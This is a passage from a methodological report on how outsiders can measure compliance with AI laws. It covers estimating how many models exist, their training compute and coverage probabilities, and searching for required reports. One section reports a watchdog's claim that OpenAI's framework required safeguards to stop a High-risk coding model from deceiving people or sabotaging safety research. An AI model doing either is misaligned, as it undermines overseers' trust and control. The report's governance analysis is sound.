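Most public lists of AI models are not independent, partly because their compilers copy from one another. Epoch searched leaderboards and Hugging Face to build its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That list would overlap heavily with a leaderboard, but much of the overlap would only reflect Epoch's use of leaderboards as a source.

Lists are also dependent because some models are better known than others, even if the compilers never look at each other's work. A model from a leading company is likely to appear in news reports, in databases and on leaderboards, while one from a small company may appear in none of them. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains how such differences can make two lists dependent overall, even when they are independent within each group.

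For example, suppose there are 50 famous models and 50 obscure ones. Two lists each contain 80% of the famous models and 20% of the obscure ones, and within each group the lists are independent. Each list then has 50 models, and they share 34 (32 famous and 2 obscure). The formula gives about 7 or 8 unseen models and a total of roughly 74, but there are actually 34 unseen models, 32 of them obscure, and the total is 100. The odds ratio here is about 4.5, so the figure of 5 used above is not an extreme assumption.

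Positive dependence between the lists often makes the simple two-list method underestimate populations in public health and demography too, as *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes, citing Hook and Regal (1982).

The estimate can also be too high if the lists cover different kinds of models. Many models on sites that host downloadable weights are missing from a large provider's API catalogue, and vice versa. Comparing the two would show little overlap and so produce a huge estimate of unseen models, most of which might not exist.

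#### Possible remedies

One remedy is to split the models into groups and estimate each group separately. In the example above, this correctly gives 2 unseen famous models and 32 unseen obscure ones. In practice, the estimate for the obscure group would be very sensitive to small changes in overlap, because the lists share only two of its models. If they had shared three, the estimate would have fallen from 32 to about 16, and if they had shared only one, it would have risen to 81. Splitting also may not remove all the dependence, as *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) points out.

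Another option is to add a third list. Suppose list C has 39 models, of which 24 are on both A and B, 6 are on A but not B, 4 are on B but not A, and 5 are on neither. The measurer can see how many of the models on C were missed by both A and B, and can therefore calculate the odds ratio of A and B among those 39 models, which is (24 × 5) ÷ (6 × 4) = 5.

If the odds ratio is also 5 among models that aren't on list C, the measurer can estimate how many are missing from all three lists. Outside list C, 12 models are on both A and B, 18 are only on A and 5 are only on B. That gives 5 × (18 × 5) ÷ 12, or about 38 missing models. The three lists contain 74 distinct models, so the estimated total is about 112.

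This is better than assuming independence, but it replaces one untestable assumption with another. Models on list C were visible enough for somebody to list them, and lists A and B might be related differently among models that nobody has listed. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If one of the five models found only on list C turned out to be a duplicate, the estimated total would drop from about 112 to 103.

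Adding more lists doesn't solve the underlying problem. With three lists there are eight possible combinations of presence and absence, but the measurer can observe only seven, because models absent from every list go unseen. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that the usual statistical model always has one more unknown than the data can determine, so the measurer has to assume something about how the lists relate, and that the usual assumption becomes harder to interpret with more than three lists. Citing Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, it adds that if the lists are irreparably dependent, the data cannot identify the population's size.

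Capture-recapture may still help set a lower bound. Even if the data can't show how dependent the lists are, knowledge of the subject can sometimes indicate the direction of the dependence, as *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) suggests. If both lists favour famous models, the dependence is almost certainly positive. In the example with lists A and B, it would be reasonable to treat 75 as a low estimate of the total and to show 99 as the result of one plausible degree of dependence. If the lists specialise in different kinds of model, it is safer to report only the 69 distinct models.

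### Models used only inside a company

None of these calculations can count models that a company uses internally and never announces. Capture-recapture requires every model to have some chance of appearing on the lists, and an unannounced internal model has none. If a company trained ten more of them, no public list would change and the estimate would stay at 75.

The list could miss quite a few models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch says a lab with 1 million could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. This capacity only sets an upper limit on how many such models OpenAI could have trained. The actual number could be lower, because OpenAI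 also uses its chips to serve around a billion users and many of its experiments may be far smaller than GPT-4.

These internal models matter mainly for the EU's notification duty and the American summaries about internal use. An outsider measuring compliance with those duties should say that the estimate covers only publicly known models. Counting the rest would require information from inside the companies or from the cloud companies whose computers they rent.

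## Judging whether each model passes the threshold

Information from inside the companies would also settle which of the publicly known models a law covers. Without it, an outsider has to estimate how much compute each candidate model took to train and compare that with the threshold. Most estimates are too rough for a yes or no, so the outsider gives each model a coverage probability, the estimated chance that the duty applies to it.

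### Estimating training compute

#### From parameters and data

The most reliable estimates usually come from two numbers that some developers publish. One is the model's parameter count, meaning how many numerical values it learns in training. The other is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. For most language models, a simple formula links them to compute:

> Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

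For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the model trains on the same data several times, the tokens count each time.

The European Commission applies this formula to several unnamed models in its guidelines. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the EU's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above that figure, so a measurer who sorted models by parameter count alone would misclassify both.

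#### From hardware

If the developer doesn't publish the amount of data, the measurer can sometimes work from the chips instead:

> Training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it can perform in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice.

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The chips have a peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying these gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold. But Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. At 30%, the total would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. This is why Epoch prefers to count operations from parameters and data when it has enough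 information.

The measurer also needs to know the number format used in training, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported that training took a week on one chip, but they didn't report the precision. Epoch thinks the precision could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

When both methods are possible, comparing their results is useful. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, list agreement between methods as one way to verify a declared figure, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. Suppose a developer reports 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which implies 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Journalists report that training used 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, that implies about 2 × 10^25 FLOP,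 which would put the model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold instead of below it. The developer may have left later training stages out of its token count, or some of the chips may have been doing other work. The measurer can't tell which, but now knows not to treat 9 × 10^24 as a firm figure.

#### From benchmark scores

For many commercial models, neither the parameters nor the hardware is public, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the point on the curve that matches the score of the model in question and reads off the compute.

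For example, suppose the fitted curve for a benchmark is

> score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(x − 25)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. A model with 10^25 FLOP would be expected to score 50%. An unknown model scores 65%, which corresponds to x = 25.31, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Small differences in the score matter a lot here. A score of 60% would have given 1.6 × 10^25 and a score of 70% about 2.7 × 10^25. Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, and Epoch also takes account of what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

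A bigger problem is that some developers get more out of their compute than others. If the unknown model's developer was twice as efficient as the developers of the comparison models, the true figure would be about 10^25, almost exactly on the threshold. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For its estimates of leading language models from 2024, it used only comparison models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A measurer working in late 2026 would need newer comparison models whose compute is public.

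### Why the inputs are getting scarcer

Developers are publishing less of this information than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that training compute was among the topics on which they disclosed least. AI21 Labs, for example, gave no figure in 2025, although in 2024 it had disclosed that its flagship model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would have made the model easy to place between the EU's two thresholds.

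Disclosure may be worst among the companies that train the largest models. xAI developed Grok 4, which had the largest publicly known training run, and tied for the lowest overall score in the index, at 14 out of 100. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, were not among the companies that Epoch checked first for models above 10^25 FLOP. The overall scores cover many topics besides compute, so they are only weak evidence about compute disclosure. If the pattern is real, outsiders have the best data on models far below the higher thresholds.

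### What counts as training compute

Even someone with full access to a developer's records would need to know which computations to include. The European Commission counts compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model passes the 10^25 threshold, it uses cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

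| Activity | Counts towards cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "teacher" model whose knowledge is distilled into this one | No |
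| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

The exclusion of teacher models probably matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 4 × 10^24, the student is below the EU threshold even though its abilities partly come from a much larger training run. If the teacher generates private training data for the student, the compute used to generate that data counts, but the compute used to train the teacher still doesn't.

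Several months before the guidelines came out, Casper and colleagues argued for a broader count. They would include the teacher's compute and the compute used on abandoned development branches, because a narrow count gives developers a reason to move compute into exempt activities. Under their rule, the total for the student in this example would be 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Anyone measuring compliance with the EU's law has to use the EU's count, though the broader one may be a better rule for legislators to adopt.

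Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%, and they should document their assumptions. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. With any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold, so an honest provider in this range might not notify the Commission about a model that actually passed it. Outsiders could never identify such a case, because their own errors are much larger than 30%.

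#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high and wrongly puts the model above the threshold. This is an easy mistake to make because developers often advertise the total parameter count.

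#### Synthetic data

The usual formula covers the compute used to train on synthetic data but not the compute used to generate it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 20 trillion tokens of text, and the developer keeps the best 2 trillion to train a new model of the same size. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing the data takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the 2 trillion tokens kept takes only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU count includes both, but an outsider who knows only how much data the developer kept would miss most of the compute.

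#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The attempts resemble synthetic data, so under the Commission's general rule the compute used to generate them should count, even for attempts the developer discards. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, each training token takes 6 operations per parameter to train on and 8 to generate the four attempts, for a total of 14, more than twice the 6 that the usual formula gives. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a developer generated or kept.

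Epoch AI's database has a main column for training compute, which includes pre-training and any earlier model the developer built on, and a separate column for fine-tuning compute. Both the EU and the American states count fine-tuning, so the measurer should add the two columns for models near a threshold.

Most of these omissions lower the estimate. For a recent reasoning model, an estimate based only on published parameters and pre-training data is best treated as a minimum, and the measurer should raise it if there is evidence of heavy training after pre-training.

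### Turning an estimate into a coverage probability

Epoch AI grades the uncertainty of each entry in its database. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. A Speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, which includes both the EU and the American thresholds.

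Epoch AI's full documentation defines these ranges as 90% confidence intervals, though the summary on its data page describes them only as levels of accuracy. That definition dates from June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. On average, the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten.

To get a probability from a range, the measurer also has to assume how the errors are distributed within it. A simple assumption is that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The coverage probability is then

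> Φ(1.645 × log(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ log(error factor))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The 1.645 appears because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre.

If a model has a Confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25, z is 1.645 × log 2 ÷ log 3 = 1.645 × 0.301 ÷ 0.477, or about 1.04. About 85% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the coverage probability is 0.85. It is 0.69 for a Likely estimate of the same size and 0.63 for a Speculative one.

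Only the ratio between the estimate and the threshold matters, so one table works for every law:

| Estimate ÷ threshold | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10 | more than 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Epoch's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is five times the American threshold. The probability that Grok 4 passed the threshold would be 0.99 if the estimate were rated Confident and 0.78 if it were rated Speculative.

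The Speculative column shows why the measurer shouldn't just count the models estimated to be above the threshold. A model estimated at ten times the threshold still has a 13% chance of being below it, and a model estimated at a tenth of the threshold has the same chance of being above it. A long list of models with estimates that low therefore probably includes a few that the law covers. The measurer can account for this uncertainty by using the probabilities to calculate a compliance rate later.

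#### How far to trust these probabilities

Epoch gives the width of the range but not the shape of the distribution, so the bell curve is the measurer's assumption. If every value within the 90% range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities for an estimate of twice the threshold would fall from 0.85, 0.69 and 0.63 to about 0.78, 0.64 and 0.59, which is too small a change to worry about.

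Epoch also gives each entry a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is most uncertain. If a developer discloses its exact training compute but only hints at the amount of data, the entry could have a Speculative grade even though the compute figure is precise. The table would then give a probability much too close to 0.5. Epoch writes notes on how it made each estimate, and the measurer should read them for any model near a threshold.

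A more serious problem is that large models are rare. In 2025, Epoch counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but only 33 above 10^25. A very uncertain estimate of 2 × 10^25 is therefore more likely to be an overestimate for one of the many smaller models than an underestimate for one of the few larger ones. If Epoch's ranges reflect only measurement error, and if models become rarer at a steady rate from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and beyond, the probability that a model estimated at twice the threshold is really above it falls to about 0.76 for Confident estimates, 0.42 for Likely and 0.24 for Speculative. A model with a Speculative estimate of twice the threshold would then probably be below it.

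It isn't clear how much of this correction to apply. Epoch's staff presumably already consider what is plausible for a given developer when they make a Speculative estimate, so the full correction would count that information twice. The correction should also be smaller for a company with enormous computing resources than for an unfamiliar startup. A reasonable approach is to use the table for the main result, apply the full correction as a check, and report both if the compliance rates differ noticeably.

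The measurer should replace the formula whenever better evidence is available. If a provider states publicly that its model falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules, the coverage probability should be close to 1, whatever Epoch's estimate is.

### When passing the threshold isn't enough

The EU's lower tier of duties applies to general-purpose models, and a model may not be general-purpose even if it meets the indicative criterion for both compute (10^23 FLOP) and type of output. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. It generates text and was trained with ten times the threshold compute, but the duties don't apply to it because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that can only generate music, turn text into speech, or sharpen images. In exceptional cases, a model below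 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

The measurer can multiply probabilities to estimate how likely a model is to be covered. If there is an 85% chance that an audio model used more than 10^23 FLOP, and an 80% chance that it would count as general-purpose if it did, the coverage probability is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The measurer has to judge the second probability after reading the model's documentation or trying it, but for ordinary chatbots it will be close to 1.

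### Triggers based on capabilities

The legal test for the EU's upper tier is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that it does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports treating compute this way, arguing that compute thresholds should pick out models for closer examination and that regulators should complement them with other metrics.

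An efficient model below 10^25 FLOP could therefore belong in the upper tier because of what it can do. The benchmark method may overestimate the compute of such a model, but this error matters less if the model meets the capability test anyway. The duty to notify is narrower. Unless the Commission adopts further tests, a provider has to notify only if its model passes the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the upper tier. Anyone measuring compliance with the duty to notify should therefore use compute alone, but should also consider highly capable models below the threshold when measuring compliance with the other upper-tier duties.

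The Commission can also designate a model as upper-tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Outsiders can't predict a designation from compute. The simplest treatment is to keep the coverage probability unchanged until the Commission announces a designation, then set it to 1 from that date.

A provider can successfully challenge the presumption and take its model out of the tier, which lowers the probability that a model is in the tier. If the measurer thinks 5% of models above the threshold have left this way, a probability of 0.85 becomes about 0.81. There is no public rebuttal rate to base that 5% on, so it would be clearer to make no deduction and say so.

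#### Counting users

A model's reach is also one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate it for the upper tier. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but reaching that number doesn't automatically put the model in the upper tier, because the Commission still has to make the decision.

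Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose using reach more systematically. They define it as the number of people who directly interact with a model through a website, app or API. Providers above certain thresholds would report monthly user numbers to the regulator. They argue that a politically biased model, for example, could influence public debate if millions of people used it, even if its capabilities were unremarkable. The study is outside advice written for the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

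If the EU adopted something like this, the set of covered models would include some small but popular ones that could not be identified from compute estimates. The set would also change more often, because a model's user numbers can rise above a threshold one month and fall below it the next, while its training compute never goes down. Röttger and colleagues consider public information and surveys as ways to measure reach, which would give outsiders at least some evidence to use.

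#### Duties that depend on the developer's own tests

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the risk framework it publishes. The framework can require particular safeguards once a model reaches a capability level that the developer defines and tests for itself. To measure compliance with that duty, an outsider has to know which models reached which levels.

Judging whether a model passes a threshold can be difficult even for its developer. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the safety report released with the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

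The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group claimed that the framework required special safeguards to stop a High-risk model from doing things like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

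The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

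Both sides treated SB 53 as applying to OpenAI but disagreed about whether one clause of OpenAI's framework applied to this model. The critics have a point about the timing, because a developer that can explain its framework when it releases a model can also narrow it then. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, and it faced the accusation partly because it was cautious enough to treat the model as High. A less careful developer might have rated the same model lower and owed no extra safeguards under either reading.

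The dispute doesn't affect a count of published frameworks, but it changes the denominator when measuring whether developers follow them. Suppose four other models had clearly triggered safeguards of this kind and their developers had implemented them all. The compliance rate would be four out of five, or 80%, if the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and the Midas Project's factual claim is right. It would be four out of four, or 100%, if the clause didn't apply.

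Giving GPT-5.3-Codex a coverage probability of 0.5 would hide this disagreement in a single number. A ruling on what the clause means could settle it for every model under the same framework, but better compute data wouldn't. The measurer should calculate the rate under each reading and publish both.

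## Finding the reports and interpreting their absence

Once each candidate model has a coverage probability, the measurer can look for its report. If no report turns up, the measurer may have looked in the wrong place. A careful search makes this less likely and gives some idea of how often it happens.

### The search for New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have the tool independently audited for race and gender bias every year and post the report on their website. They must also tell applicants that the tool will assess them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched for these reports and notices a few months after the law took effect, well before the State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of it.

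They combined employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates with leading internship providers and employers whose audit reports they had already found in a pilot study. They then removed companies that were far from New York or had no US presence, which left 511 employers, and drew 391 of those at random.

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a job seeker might. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They recorded anything that might count, and the researchers then checked it. Only 31% of the possible audit reports they recorded were actual audit reports.

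| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

Even 5% may be too high for a typical employer in this pool. The pilot had found reports from 14 employers. If all 14 were in the pool of 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them. That would leave about 7 reports among the other 380 employers, or just under 2%. This calculation is rough because some of the 14 may have qualified for the pool anyway.

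### A search procedure for AI model reports

New York's employers put their documents in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, and students looking for an audit report clicked through 19 pages on average. AI providers are fewer, and the EU's explanatory notice tells them where to post training summaries, though some of those have been hard to find too. For each model, it makes sense to start where the law says the report should be:

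1. The provider's official website, including the model's own page and any legal or transparency pages.
2. Every place where the provider distributes the model, such as its Hugging Face page or API documentation.
3. A web search for the provider, the model and the document's official title, then the same search restricted to the provider's website. If the provider works mainly in another language, repeat both searches in that language.
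4. Any collection of reports kept by a regulator, researchers or a campaign group.
5. A web archive, in case the provider has moved or deleted the page.
6. A message to the provider.

Two people should go through the first five steps independently, and thirty minutes each is a reasonable first pass. That limit suited the New York study because it was partly testing whether an ordinary job seeker could find the documents. If both people find nothing, someone who wants to know whether a report exists should search for longer. The time limits should be the same for every provider, because a measurer who spends longer on famous companies will find more of their reports.

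The searchers should save a dated copy of everything they find. One New York employer took its audit report down before the students began, but a public record survives because other people had archived it. Two results in the report were below the 80% level that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Finding no archived copy is much weaker evidence that a report was never posted, because web archives miss many pages.

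Before recording an absence, the measurer should ask the provider for either a link to the report or the reason that none is due. In the New York study, the nonprofit Consumer Reports sent two rounds of emails to employers. According to *Null Compliance*, 26 employers completed the follow-up survey, out of 387 emails sent, and two of the audit reports found this way were new to the researchers. With a response rate of 7%, an employer's silence is weak evidence about whether it had a report. If the 26 had been typical, full replies would have revealed about 30 more reports. They probably weren't typical, because an employer with a report to show has more reason to answer, but the students may still have missed quite a few.

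### How many reports the searchers missed

The capture-recapture formula used earlier for lists of models can also use the two searchers' results to estimate how many reports both of them missed. Suppose there are 50 covered models. Searcher A finds reports for 30 of them and searcher B for 28, with 24 models in common.

> Missed reports = (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both = (6 × 4) ÷ 24 = 1

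A and B together found 34 of an estimated 35 reports, so their joint search missed about 3%. A found 24 of the 28 reports that B found, which suggests that A working alone would miss about 14%.

The calculation should use only documents that someone has verified. If A records a privacy policy by mistake and B doesn't, it will look like a report that B missed, and the estimate will be too high.

As with lists of models, the estimate will usually be too low, because a well-hidden report is hard for both people to find. With an odds ratio of 5, the number of missed reports is 5 instead of 1. The share of models with a report would then be 78% (39 of 50), compared with 70% if the searchers missed one and 68% if they missed none.

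Searchers can check their results against reports that come to light in some other way. If providers' replies reveal ten existing reports and the searchers had already found eight of them, the search missed 20% of that group. The New York researchers initially assigned each employer to two students, which would have allowed the two-searcher calculation, but they don't report how often the two students' findings matched.

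### Why a report might be missing

Even with a perfect search, the New York researchers would have found no audit report for hundreds of employers, and they could not have told which of those employers had broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. They stress that the term describes what the public knows, not the employer's actual status, which is either compliant or noncompliant.

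The first column below lists their seven possible explanations for a missing document. The other columns give an interpretation of the employer's legal position and a rough equivalent for AI models.

| Explanation | Has the employer broken the law? | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use a hiring tool of this kind | No | The model is not covered |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | A small provider has never heard of the AI Act |
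| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong | A provider estimates its compute at just below the threshold |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Probably | A provider is still writing its summary after launch |
| It has an audit but withholds it to limit legal risk | Yes | A provider fears copyright claims if it describes its data |
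| It has an audit and sends the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice | The law lets the provider send the document privately |
| It has posted the document somewhere obscure | Probably not | The summary is buried in a legal page |

There is some evidence that employers withheld audits. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Only 9 of the 386 measurements in published reports fell below the 80% level. That is what one would expect if employers mostly published favourable results, though Wright and colleagues say they can't prove from their data that employers did this.

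Some missing reports also have innocent explanations. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

### Can outsiders measure non-compliance?

Wright and colleagues conclude that research can measure a compliance rate but not a non-compliance rate. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the two rates add up to 100% and need the same denominator. They later say that the unknown denominator prevents any claim about the percentage of employers in compliance. Their 5% is the share of sampled employers with an audit report, whether or not the law covered them.

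A more defensible claim is that outsiders can identify compliance but not non-compliance. Even then, some apparent compliance may be voluntary. One New York employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

Coverage sometimes depends on facts that only the regulated party knows. Local Law 144 covers a tool if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The software company's leaked customer list would show who used the tool, but not how much weight they gave its score.

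The same thing can happen when an organisation classifies its own systems. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI uses that US federal agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of 272 were no longer in the category that required details of impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Most of these entries gave either no reason or a template sentence, so a reader couldn't tell whether the change was justified.

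A missing report suggests a breach when outsiders can establish that the rules cover the model. Suppose a provider launches a general-purpose chatbot in March 2026, sells subscriptions in France, and publishes parameter and token counts that imply 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The EU almost certainly requires a training summary. If two searches and an email find no summary, it is reasonable to call this an apparent breach. Coverage under the American laws is harder to establish because few developers disclose whether they have passed 10^26 FLOP.

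Useful evidence of coverage includes technical papers, terms of service for EU customers, court documents and filings under other laws. Procurement records can show that a company supplied a model to a customer in the EU, but they usually won't show the model's compute. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that procurement records and official inventories are more likely to show which AI models a government has licensed or acknowledged than which government bodies routinely use them.

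The measurer should look for independent evidence that each model is covered, even when the model has a report. Suppose the law covers ten models and six have reports. If the measurer identifies covered models only by reading reports, they will find only those six, and compliance will appear to be 100% instead of 60%.

### A test with independent evidence: federal AI inventories

An executive order of December 2020 required most US federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. As in New York, a missing document was ambiguous, because the order didn't say whether an agency with no AI had to publish a statement saying so. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) partly solved this problem with evidence from before the order.

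They started with a list of 278 agencies and removed those that were exempt or defunct, which left 220. In late 2022, after the publication deadline, they ran the same four searches for each agency. They tried the web address that official guidance recommended, a general web search, a search of the agency's own site, and a central government collection.

They then narrowed the group to agencies with more than 400 employees, and then to those with known AI uses, based on a 2020 report, co-written by Ho, on a 2019 search for machine learning at federal agencies. They also calculated each result twice, once counting sub-agencies separately and once counting them as part of their parent agency.

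| Agencies | No inventory, sub-agencies counted separately | No inventory, parent agencies only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| Large | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Large, with known AI use | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The top row has the same weakness as the New York result, since many of those agencies may have had no AI to report. The bottom row is much better evidence of non-compliance. For example, public documents described a machine learning system that the Internal Revenue Service was using to detect tax refund fraud, but neither the service nor its parent, the Treasury, had published an inventory.

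The study's text says that only 11 of the 23 parent agencies in the bottom row had published an inventory, but its tables show that 12 had and 11 had not.

The evidence of AI use was three years old by the time of the search, and it included tools that agencies had only considered. Lawrence and colleagues therefore rechecked the 23 parent agencies. Current use was unclear for two, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission, neither of which had an inventory. Excluding these two agencies, the figure is 9 of 21, or 43%.

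The Department of Housing and Urban Development published a statement that it had no relevant AI uses, but the 2020 report had found some. The study counts the department as having published in the first two rows of the table and as non-compliant in the last. If publishing any document were enough to comply, the non-compliance figure would fall to 8 of 21, or 38%.

A range of 38% to 48% is still informative, but only about large agencies whose AI use was visible from outside in 2019. It can't be applied to the other 55 parent agencies, which may have had less AI or been less open about it.

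An inventory can also include entries that don't belong in it. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found that two included uses the agencies later decided were not AI.

These results describe an early round of reporting. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the latest inventory, released in April 2026, covers 56 agencies and 3,611 AI uses. Agencies are reporting much more than they did in that early round, but the totals don't show how many agencies that use AI are missing from the inventory.

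### When the report is confidential

None of this works for confidential notifications, because outsiders can't see who has filed one, whether it was complete and on time, or whether the European Commission questioned it.

A provider's public statement that it has notified the Commission is worth recording as a claim. Silence doesn't suggest a breach, because a provider that complied has no particular reason to announce it. A model's place on an official list doesn't prove that the provider notified the Commission, because the Commission may have discovered the model itself.

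For duties like this, the measurer should record compliance as unobservable instead of recording reports as missing. Lawrence and colleagues did something similar when they checked 45 requirements in two executive orders and a federal law. They classified 26 (58%) as "not known", often because nobody had to report publicly on whether the requirement had been carried out.

### Coding the results

For published reports, every model on the candidate list can have one of four codes:

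| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
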